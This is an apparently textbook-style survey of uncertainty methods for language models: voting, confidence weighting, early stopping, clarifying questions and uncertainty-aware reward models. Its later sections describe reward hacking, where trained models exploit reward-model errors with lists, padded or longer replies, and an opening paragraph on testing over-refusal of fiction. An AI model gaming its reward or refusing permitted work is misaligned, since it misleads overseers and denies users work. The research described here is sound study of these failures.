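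A builder can test for this with matched requests. One version of a scene might centre on a poisoning and the other on a burst pipe, with the same characters, length and style, and with neither asking for usable instructions. If the system refuses or waters down the poisoning more often, the difference measures how much it restricts fiction because of the subject. The test also needs some requests that use a story as cover for real instructions, since a system could otherwise pass by approving anything labelled as fiction.

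## Choosing among answers, stopping and asking questions while reasoning

The filters described so far check a request or a finished reply. A system can also use uncertainty while the model is still working, without changing the model's weights. It can choose among several attempts at a problem, decide when to stop reasoning, or ask the user for missing facts.

### Majority voting

A model that gets a problem wrong once may get it right on most other attempts. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, takes advantage of this. The system samples $m$ solutions, reads the final answer $a_i$ from each and returns the most common one:

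$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if solution $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The working can differ between solutions, since only the final answers count.

Majority voting can take many samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give the example of a question with two possible answers and a model that picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If each right answer counted twice as much as each wrong one, fewer than ten samples would be enough. In practice, voting can take many more samples. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report that majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 68% to 82%, but took 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million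 extra tokens.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Taubenfeld and colleagues' method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), gives more weight to solutions that the model rates as more likely to be right:

1. Sample several solutions.
2. Add a short prompt after each one that asks the model to rate it, and record the confidence $c_i$.
3. Turn the confidences into weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

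4. Add up the weights behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total.

The temperature $T$ here is separate from the one used in sampling. It sets how much confidence counts compared with the number of votes.

Suppose a user asks for the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The right answer is $100, but it is easy to add 20% of $80 and get $96 instead. Suppose three of five solutions make that mistake, with confidences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the other two answer $100, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90.

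| Temperature $T$ | Weight behind $96 | Weight behind $100 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.60 | 0.40 | $96 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | $96 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | $100 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | $100 |

A high temperature $T$ selects the most common answer, while a very low one selects the answer from the single most confident solution. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned $T$ for each model and each way of measuring confidence, using a tenth of the data.

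CISC was tested on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. The best measure of confidence was P(True), here the probability of the token that marks a solution as correct. With this measure, ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, a reduction of 46%. When both methods used ten samples, CISC's accuracy was 1.1% higher than the unweighted method's in relative terms. Rating a solution takes a prompt of about 20 tokens and one generated token, whereas the solution usually takes hundreds.

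### Ranking answers to the same question

A well-calibrated confidence score can be useless for weighting votes among answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If its confidence is 95% for every answer to an easy question and 5% for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But all answers to the same question then have equal weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

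Confidence scores help voting when they are higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues measure this with within-question discrimination (WQD), the percentage of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The jacket example has six such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so the WQD is 100%. AUROC is similar but usually also compares answers to different questions.

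| Measure of confidence | Calibration error after rescaling | WQD | Samples saved by CISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saved the fewest samples, while ranking the four measures by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved. This comparison covers only four measures, and even the best WQD is not far above 50%, so the model's judgement of its own solutions was only slightly informative.

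*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem in models trained to output their confidence. Weighting votes by confidence raised average accuracy by 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points in two models and lowered it by 0.8 points in a third. The third model used only a few coarse confidence levels, so the weights barely distinguished its answers.

### Deep Think with Confidence

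Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, reads confidence from the token probabilities while the model reasons. For each token, it averages the surprisal of the $k$ most probable candidates:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

A high value means high confidence, even though $C_i$ is an average of surprisals. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others are very improbable, and their high surprisals raise the average. $C_i$ is 3.46 nats for four candidates with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, compared with 1.39 nats for four candidates at 0.25 each.

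Averaging confidence over a whole reasoning trace can hide one bad stretch, so DeepConf also averages over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens. It can score a trace by its least confident window, by the least confident tenth of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the highest-scoring traces and takes a weighted vote among them. The table compares a majority vote over 512 traces with a weighted vote among the 10% that score highest on their last 2,048 tokens. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

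| Model and competition | One trace | Majority vote | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain comes from discarding traces. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 traces and weighted them by average confidence, accuracy was never more than 0.4 points above a majority vote. Discarding 90% of the traces is risky, as the last row shows, because a model can be most confident in its wrong solutions. Keeping the most confident 90% was safer but gained much less.

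DeepConf can also save compute by abandoning weak traces before they finish. For each question, the system first completes 16 traces and uses them to set a confidence cutoff. It then stops any new trace whose confidence falls below the cutoff in any window. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight or it reaches the limit of 512 traces. With the strict cutoff, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 than with a majority vote over 512 traces, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. On HMMT it used 76.2% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%.

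### A 2026 test of confidence weighting

More recent results are less encouraging. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five would have counted as significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

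The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting therefore raised accuracy by at most about 0.8 percentage points, and only by that much if the majority was wrong every time they differed.

Differences in study design may partly explain the conflict with the 2025 results. Taubenfeld and colleagues used more than a thousand questions from each dataset, while Althoubi's benchmarks have between 83 and 500 problems, too few to detect a 1% gain reliably. DeepConf's largest gains came from discarding most of a pool of 512 traces, whereas keeping the top 10% of eight samples would leave about one. So Althoubi's results are good evidence against reweighting a few samples, but they don't rule out that filtering a large pool helps.

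Althoubi also found that a high probability for Qwen3-8B's final answer was a sign of correctness when reasoning was switched off, but a sign of error when it was on. A builder should therefore repeat the test whenever the reasoning settings change, and count how many final answers the weighting corrects and how many it makes wrong.

### Spending more effort on doubtful steps

Extra computation can also go into single steps of one solution. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MUR*, describe Momentum Uncertainty guided Reasoning, which finds the steps that need it. For each step, MUR computes the average surprisal per token, $m_t$, and keeps a running average that gives recent steps more weight:

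$$M_t = \alpha M_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, m_t$$

The running average starts at zero. A step gets extra work if its uncertainty exceeds the running average by a set margin:

$$m_t > M_{t-1} + \ln(1/\gamma)$$

Yan and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.9, which makes the margin 0.105 nats. A smaller $\gamma$ widens the margin, so fewer steps get extra work. Here is an invented solution with four steps:

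| Step | Uncertainty $m_t$ | Running average before the step | Limit | Extra work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.105 | no |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.110 | no |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.118 | yes |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.147 | no |

For step 3, the system might sample several versions and keep the best, or have a second model criticize the step. If every step had an uncertainty of 0.30, the running average would rise until the limit passed 0.30, and the extra work would stop after ten steps. MUR therefore does extra work when uncertainty rises suddenly, but stops if the uncertainty persists.

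Three small Qwen3 models wrote an average of four to six steps per solution on mathematics and science questions, and MUR gave extra work to fewer than one step per solution on average. Compared with giving every step extra work, MUR cut computation by more than 45% on average and raised accuracy by 0.33 to 3.46 percentage points. When Yan and colleagues gave extra work to the same number of randomly chosen steps, accuracy was lower than when every step received it, so the choice of steps matters.

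The savings were much smaller when the extra work was the model's own long reasoning mode. Token use fell by about 10% for the two smaller models and rose by 1.4% for the largest. The method also relies on the model's token probabilities reflecting its actual uncertainty, so a confident mistake triggers no extra work.

### Ending a reasoning trace early

While MUR is used to choose where to add computation, other methods are used to choose when to end the reasoning. The system checks at chosen points whether the model has reasoned enough, in many methods by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and having the model produce a trial answer. If the answer passes a test, the system stops. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

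Falling uncertainty is the usual reason to stop. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after each step and stops when they barely change:

$$\text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) < \tau$$

Suppose a model starts by giving each of two answers a probability of 0.50. If one step moves the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence is 0.193 nats and the reasoning should continue. If the next step moves them to 0.82 and 0.18, the divergence is only 0.001 nats and the system can stop.

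*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Razaviyayn and Feizi, 2026) tracks confidence in the trial answers instead. Correct traces often reached a confident answer early, while wrong ones tended to run long and their confidence was less reliable. A stopping rule based on this pattern used 25 to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning.

Persistent uncertainty can also be a reason to stop, because more reasoning won't supply a fact that the user left out. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that monitors signs of doubt during reasoning. One version models the intervals between words that express uncertainty and stops when a statistical test shows too many such words. A second version limits the probability of stopping too early on a well-posed question. A builder still has to decide what the model does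 after it stops. It can reply if its answer has settled, but may need to abstain or ask the user a question if doubt persists.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping rules on five models and eight benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. They replayed the same stored traces for every rule and counted the tokens spent on trial answers. Balancing accuracy against token use was particularly difficult on coding and factual questions. A single trial answer to a coding problem may take thousands of tokens, which can use up the savings from stopping early.

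The researchers also stopped traces at random points and found that correct answers sometimes became wrong as the reasoning continued. This happened more often than random variation in decoding would explain, so stopping early can prevent mistakes as well as cause them. After a forced stop, some models kept reasoning in the reply, and some correct answers were less well justified. A builder who needs sound explanations should check the retained reasoning as well as the final answer.

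### When the model is confidently wrong

Majority voting depends on wrong answers being scattered. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer will win a large enough vote. If all 60% goes to one wrong answer, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 40 samples is right only about 10% of the time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, explain that more sampling may reduce random variation but leave a shared, systematic error unchanged.

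Reasoning makes this concentration of errors more common. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. In the example above, this probability would be 1/6 if the errors were scattered and 1 if they were all the same. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, using the same weights with reasoning on and off, and the probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

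Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems for a vote to get wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on the same mathematics set, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors with or without reasoning.

Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

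*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a case in which a vote among twelve traces chose the wrong answer to a tax question because eight of them were wrong. In those eight, the model inferred that Bob was Alice's uncle and put Alice in the taxpayer's role, while in the correct traces it inferred that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother. Both descriptions of the family are correct, but the first led the model to apply the statute to the wrong person.

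Confidence weighting doesn't help if the model is confident in its mistake. If the three solutions that gave $96 for the jacket had confidences of 0.95, the weighted vote would have given $96 more support than a plain majority vote would. Early stopping has the same problem. In the two-answer example, the rule stopped once the probabilities settled at 0.82 and 0.18, and it would have stopped there whichever answer had the 0.82.

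To catch such an error, the system needs evidence beyond the model's agreement and confidence. For the jacket, it can calculate that a 20% discount on $96 gives $76.80, which contradicts the price in the question. Similarly, it can check code with software tests and facts with retrieved documents. If the question lacks a necessary fact, the system has to ask the user for it.

### Uncertainty of Thoughts, step by step

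*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method (UoT) for choosing which questions to ask. It works from a list of possibilities, one of which is true, such as the diseases a patient might have.

1. The model proposes several yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question, the model simulates both answers by sorting the possibilities into those that would lead to "yes" and those that would lead to "no".
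3. The system calculates each question's expected information gain, the average amount by which its answer would reduce the entropy.
4. The model proposes follow-up questions for each simulated answer, and the system scores those too. Repeating this builds a tree of possible conversations.
5. The system passes the scores back through the tree and asks the question with the highest expected total.
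6. After the real answer, the system removes the possibilities that it rules out and starts again.

For a yes-or-no question, the expected information gain depends only on the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\text{IG} = -p_{\text{yes}}\log_2 p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}\log_2 p_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose there are 16 equally likely diagnoses. A question that divides them into two groups of eight gives 1 bit. A question that tests for one diagnosis has a 1/16 chance of a "yes" and gives

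$$\tfrac{1}{16}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{15}{16}\log_2 \tfrac{16}{15} \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

Four questions that each halve the list always find the diagnosis. Testing for one diagnosis at a time takes about 8.4 questions on average.

UoT passes scores back in two ways. Where the next move is an answer, it weights each branch by the probability of that answer. Where the next move is a question, it takes a plain average over the proposed follow-ups. In this example, the model proposes two follow-ups after each answer, one that splits the remaining list as evenly as possible and one that tests for a single diagnosis:

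```
Question A: splits 16 into 8 and 8               gain 1.00
   yes (1/2), 8 left:  follow-ups 1.00 and 0.54, average 0.77
   no  (1/2), 8 left:  follow-ups 1.00 and 0.54, average 0.77
   expected total = 1.00 + 0.77 = 1.77 bits

Question B: tests for one diagnosis              gain 0.34
   yes (1/16), 1 left:  nothing more to learn,   average 0
   no (15/16), 15 left: follow-ups 1.00 and 0.35, average 0.68
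   expected total = 0.34 + (15/16) x 0.68 = 0.97 bits
```

The system therefore asks question A. Hu and colleagues also favour even splits more strongly by dividing each gain by $1 + |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda = 1$, question A still scores 1, but question B falls from 0.34 to 0.18.

### Results on games, diagnosis and repairs

Hu and colleagues tested UoT on the game of 20 Questions, on medical diagnosis and on finding faults in devices. GPT-4 played the person answering the questions, and the table shows the success rates when GPT-4 also asked them. The model had to come up with the possibilities itself in the middle columns and received the full list in the last two.

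| Task | Plain prompt, no list | UoT, no list | Plain prompt, full list | UoT, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 111 common items | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| 20 Questions, 1,854 things | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, 15 disease types | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

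Across five models, UoT's success rate was 38.1% higher in relative terms than the plain prompt's. It also shortened conversations. GPT-4's troubleshooting sessions with the full list fell from an average of 17.1 turns to 11.8.

A fairer comparison for UoT is a tree search whose prompt told GPT-4 to favour questions that halve the list. With the full list, this method reached 60.3% on troubleshooting, seven points below UoT, so much of UoT's gain over a plain prompt comes from the search and the instruction to halve the list. A pruned version of UoT reached 63.2% with about half as many tokens.

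UoT treats every answer as conclusive. If a patient reports no fever, it rules out every disease it has sorted as causing fever. Hu and colleagues point out that a person without a fever can still have COVID-19. A more careful system would make such diseases less probable without ruling them out.

The experiments also treated all possibilities as equally likely. If flu accounted for half of all cases, asking whether a patient has flu would give a full bit of information, even though the question tests only one of the 16 diagnoses. The formula allows for unequal probabilities, but someone has to supply them.

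### Deciding whether to ask

UoT chooses a question well, but it doesn't determine whether one is needed. In the tests in *Why Don't You Know?*, models almost never asked for clarification, and unclear questions often got low uncertainty scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to detect unclear medical questions before the model answers.

They had GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets by leaving out details, using vaguer words or adding mild contradictions. The probe reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and scores the question from 0 to 1, and the system asks for more information if the score is above 0.5. In one example, a user asked how to treat an itchy rash, and the probe gave the question 0.82. When the user explained that the rash appeared after they tried a new lotion, the score fell to 0.39 and the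 model answered.

Across four models and three test sets, the probe separated clear from unclear questions with an AUROC of 0.89 to nearly 1. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62, which is close to chance. It also took about 10 to 26 seconds per question, compared with just over one second for the probe.

Asking for clarification raised accuracy on the unclear questions by 9.48 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 4.79 points for BioMistral-7B to 17.5 points for a medical version of Llama 3, each on one of the test sets. These figures probably overstate the benefit for real patients, because the experiment simulated the user's answers. Whenever the probe flagged a question, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, which supplied exactly the missing details.

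The accuracy test also contained only unclear questions, so it did not penalize asking for clarification unnecessarily. The very high AUROC may partly reflect differences in style between the original questions and GPT-4o's rewrites, although human reviewers confirmed that the rewrites were unclear. A builder should test such a probe on real users' questions and count how often it interrupts someone who has already given enough information.

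The probe is used only to decide whether to ask a question. In the rash example, the system replied with a general request for age, symptoms, medical history and medication. A system could use a probe to detect missing information and UoT to choose the most informative question, though neither paper tests this combination.

### Requests with several good answers

Voting, early stopping and UoT are all designed for questions with one right answer. When a question has several, voting removes variety without making the answers more correct. In the desert-animal example, a camel was the most common of four answers. If each user gets one sample, users see all four animals between them, whereas the winner of a large vote would nearly always be a camel.

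An unusual but valid solution to a math problem has a better chance, because the vote counts final answers. Nine algebraic solutions and one geometric solution can all support the same number. But the user won't see the geometric solution if the system votes on the method or shows a typical solution. And if only the unusual solution avoids a common mistake, as with the minority of traces on the tax question, its answer loses the vote.

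Confidence filters may make this worse. DeepConf can discard a trace because of one stretch in which the model was unsure of the next token, and the model is likely to be unsure at an original step. Fu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results don't show whether filtering removes unusual methods.

Voting does not work for stories. Ten samples give ten different texts with one vote each, so a plain majority vote has no winner, and a weighted vote picks the text with the highest confidence, which may well be the most predictable one. DeepConf stops sampling early at 95% agreement, which stories would never reach, so it would use its whole budget. Stopping rules based on trial answers have a similar problem, since two drafts of a story can differ without either being closer to a correct version. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that MUR is hard to apply when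 the answer is continuous text.

Questions can help with creative requests, but expected information gain is a doubtful way to choose which to ask. A patient has a particular disease to identify, but a user who asks for a story may have no particular one in mind. Asking "Should it be funny?" may halve the possible plots and gain one bit of information, yet the answer could rule out a dark comedy that the user would have loved. A few questions about firm requirements, such as length or the readers' age, carry less of this risk. To choose among the resulting drafts, the system must judge their quality, which it can't do by counting matching answers.

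## Checking reward scores that may be wrong

A reward model learns from people's preferences, so it can score replies to prompts that have no single right answer. Developers use the scores to choose among replies and to train the language model. If a reply's score is too high during training, the language model may learn to write more replies like it.

### From preferences to scores

Annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

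$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

If the first reply scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability that the annotator chooses the first is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the surprisal of the annotators' choices. With scores of 2 and 1, the surprisal is 0.31 nats if the annotator chose the first reply and 1.31 nats if they chose the second.

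The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. This is harmless with a single reward model, but two reward models could seem to disagree by 100 points while ranking every reply the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a training term that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero before comparing models.

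### How training exploits errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this solution to show that scoring errors have an exponential effect. If the reward model scores one reply 2 points too high and $\beta = 1$, the error multiplies that reply's odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by about 55. Lowering $\beta$ to push harder for high scores therefore makes the model produce more of the replies that the reward model overrates.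 This is called reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a cheap way to measure overoptimization, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels pairs of replies, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and researchers track both models' scores as the language model trains. In the paper, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell.

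Eisenstein and colleagues found specific examples with human preference data of how reward models can be exploited. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training, roughly half of the replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less is less likely to contain errors. Reward models that favour confident wording could be exploited in the same way.

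### Ignorance and disagreement

A reward score may be uncertain because the reward model has seen few similar replies or because people disagree about the reply. Annotators typically agree on 60 to 75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

A reward model's ignorance is epistemic uncertainty, while disagreement among people is aleatoric uncertainty. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, three reward models that each predict 60% have learned the split correctly. If they predict 95%, 60% and 25%, at least two of them are wrong.

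Preference data often don't show this difference. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that standard training turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. Asking several people about each pair would help, but if 60% of people prefer one response, an estimate of that share from ten annotators still has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

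Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their reward model learns from ratings to output a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They use the variance to estimate human disagreement. They then train three such models and use the largest gap between the models' scores to estimate ignorance. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. The variance probably also includes anything else in the ratings that the model couldn't predict.

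On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, this method raised one model's score from 84.4 to 89.9. A version without the standard deviations reached 88.3, so most of the gain came from the extra training. Lou and colleagues recommend discarding or penalising replies with either kind of uncertainty. That makes sense when a score may be a mistake, but less sense when readers disagree because their tastes differ, as they may about a poem.

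*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also combines both kinds of uncertainty into a single discount on the reward. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in grid worlds, which are much simpler than language.

### Penalising uncertain scores

A developer can estimate ignorance by training several reward models (an ensemble) and measuring how much their scores differ. Suppose three reward models give reply A scores of 8, 2 and 5, and reply B scores of 4.5, 4.6 and 4.4. A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 4.4, so B ranks higher.

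Other rules differ in how cautious they are. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, or take the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues derive these rules from a single formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of reward models and $\beta$ controls how cautious the result is. The result approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result equals their mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times their variance.

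| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.00 | 4.40 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.50 | 4.50 | B |
| Lowest score | 2.00 | 4.40 | B |
| Formula with $\beta = 1$ | 3.05 | 4.50 | B |
| Formula with $\beta = 10$ | 4.70 | 4.50 | A |

The variance rule gives A a score of 0.50, although no reward model scored it below 2. Hahami and colleagues warn that the rule is too pessimistic at low values of $\beta$. For simplicity, they use the same $\beta$ in this rule and in the penalty for leaving the starting model, but a developer can tune the two separately.

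If A really deserves an 8, the penalty makes the developer choose B, a much worse reply. The case for a penalty is that training favors high-scoring replies, which will include more overrated ones than a random sample would.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different correction. It works with GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of replies and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise reply scores 8, but a padded one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the mean of the four replies to 9. The padded reply's advantage is 1.66 and the concise one's is −0.15.

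Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and conformal calibration sets the width of the range. Each advantage is then multiplied by a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

The noise variance comes from the width of the reply's range, and the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. If the signal variance is 4, a reply with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%. The padded reply would lose most of its influence, but the concise reply would keep a negative advantage because the formula still subtracts the original mean of 9.

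On three datasets, the scores this method marked as most certain were closer to the real ratings than the scores earlier methods picked out. On HelpSteer, one of the three, the share of variance explained rose from 0.527 to 0.543. These tests measure the reward model, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of the language models trained with it to future work.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

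Early results on ensembles were encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold model, and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 replies per prompt, the variance penalty and the lowest-score rule showed no over-optimisation, while the plain mean did. In reinforcement learning, both rules also needed a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

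Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles that shared pretraining and differed only in the final training on preferences. On Reddit summaries, as scored by a larger reward model, best-of-n sampling beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the shared-pretraining ensemble, and 90% with the separately pretrained one. Subtracting a standard deviation from the ensemble's mean score made little difference, and the plain mean was usually among the best ways to combine the scores.

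None of this prevented the lists, the long summaries or the other exploits, because all the reward models favoured them. Suppose the three reward models in the earlier example all overrate lists and score a list-style reply, C, at 9.0, 9.1 and 8.9. After the penalty, C still has 8.9, well above A and B. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and that reinforcement learning can move the model's replies into those regions.

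Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that averaging reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1. But if all of them score a type of reply 2 points too high, the average is also 2 points too high, however many models are used.

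*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure when several language models acted as evaluators for training on school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Ensembles also need a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two methods that train only one model, and no method was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and several methods did much better when they started from an existing reward model. The comparison didn't train a language model using the scores, so it can't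 show which method best prevents reward hacking.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A system can replace an uncertain score instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is more accurate but far slower.

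Their reward model reads a prompt with two replies and predicts the difference between their scores, so any arbitrary shift applied to both scores cancels out. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons, showing each pair in both orders so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position.

To estimate uncertainty, they use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which measures how far a pair is from the training data:

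1. The reward model turns the pair into a vector of features, $\phi$, and computes a raw score difference, $g$.
2. After training, one more pass through the data produces a matrix, $\Sigma$, that records which directions in the feature space the training pairs cover poorly.
3. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + c\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. It is close to 1 for a pair in well-covered territory and grows as the pair becomes less familiar.

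4. The reward model's prediction is $g/u$, so uncertainty pulls it towards a tie. If $g = 2$ and $u = 1.4$, the predicted preference falls from 88% to 81%.

This takes one model and one pass per pair, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Because $u$ measures only ignorance, the reward model would still judge a familiar pair that people disagree about. Xu and colleagues chose this because a stronger judge may not help much when people disagree.

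Under the routing rule, the system uses the reward model's prediction when $u$ is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the judge decides which reply is better or calls a tie. The system turns a clear verdict into a probability near 100% or 0%, and a tie into 50%, then converts that probability into a score difference. For example, 99% becomes a difference of 4.6.

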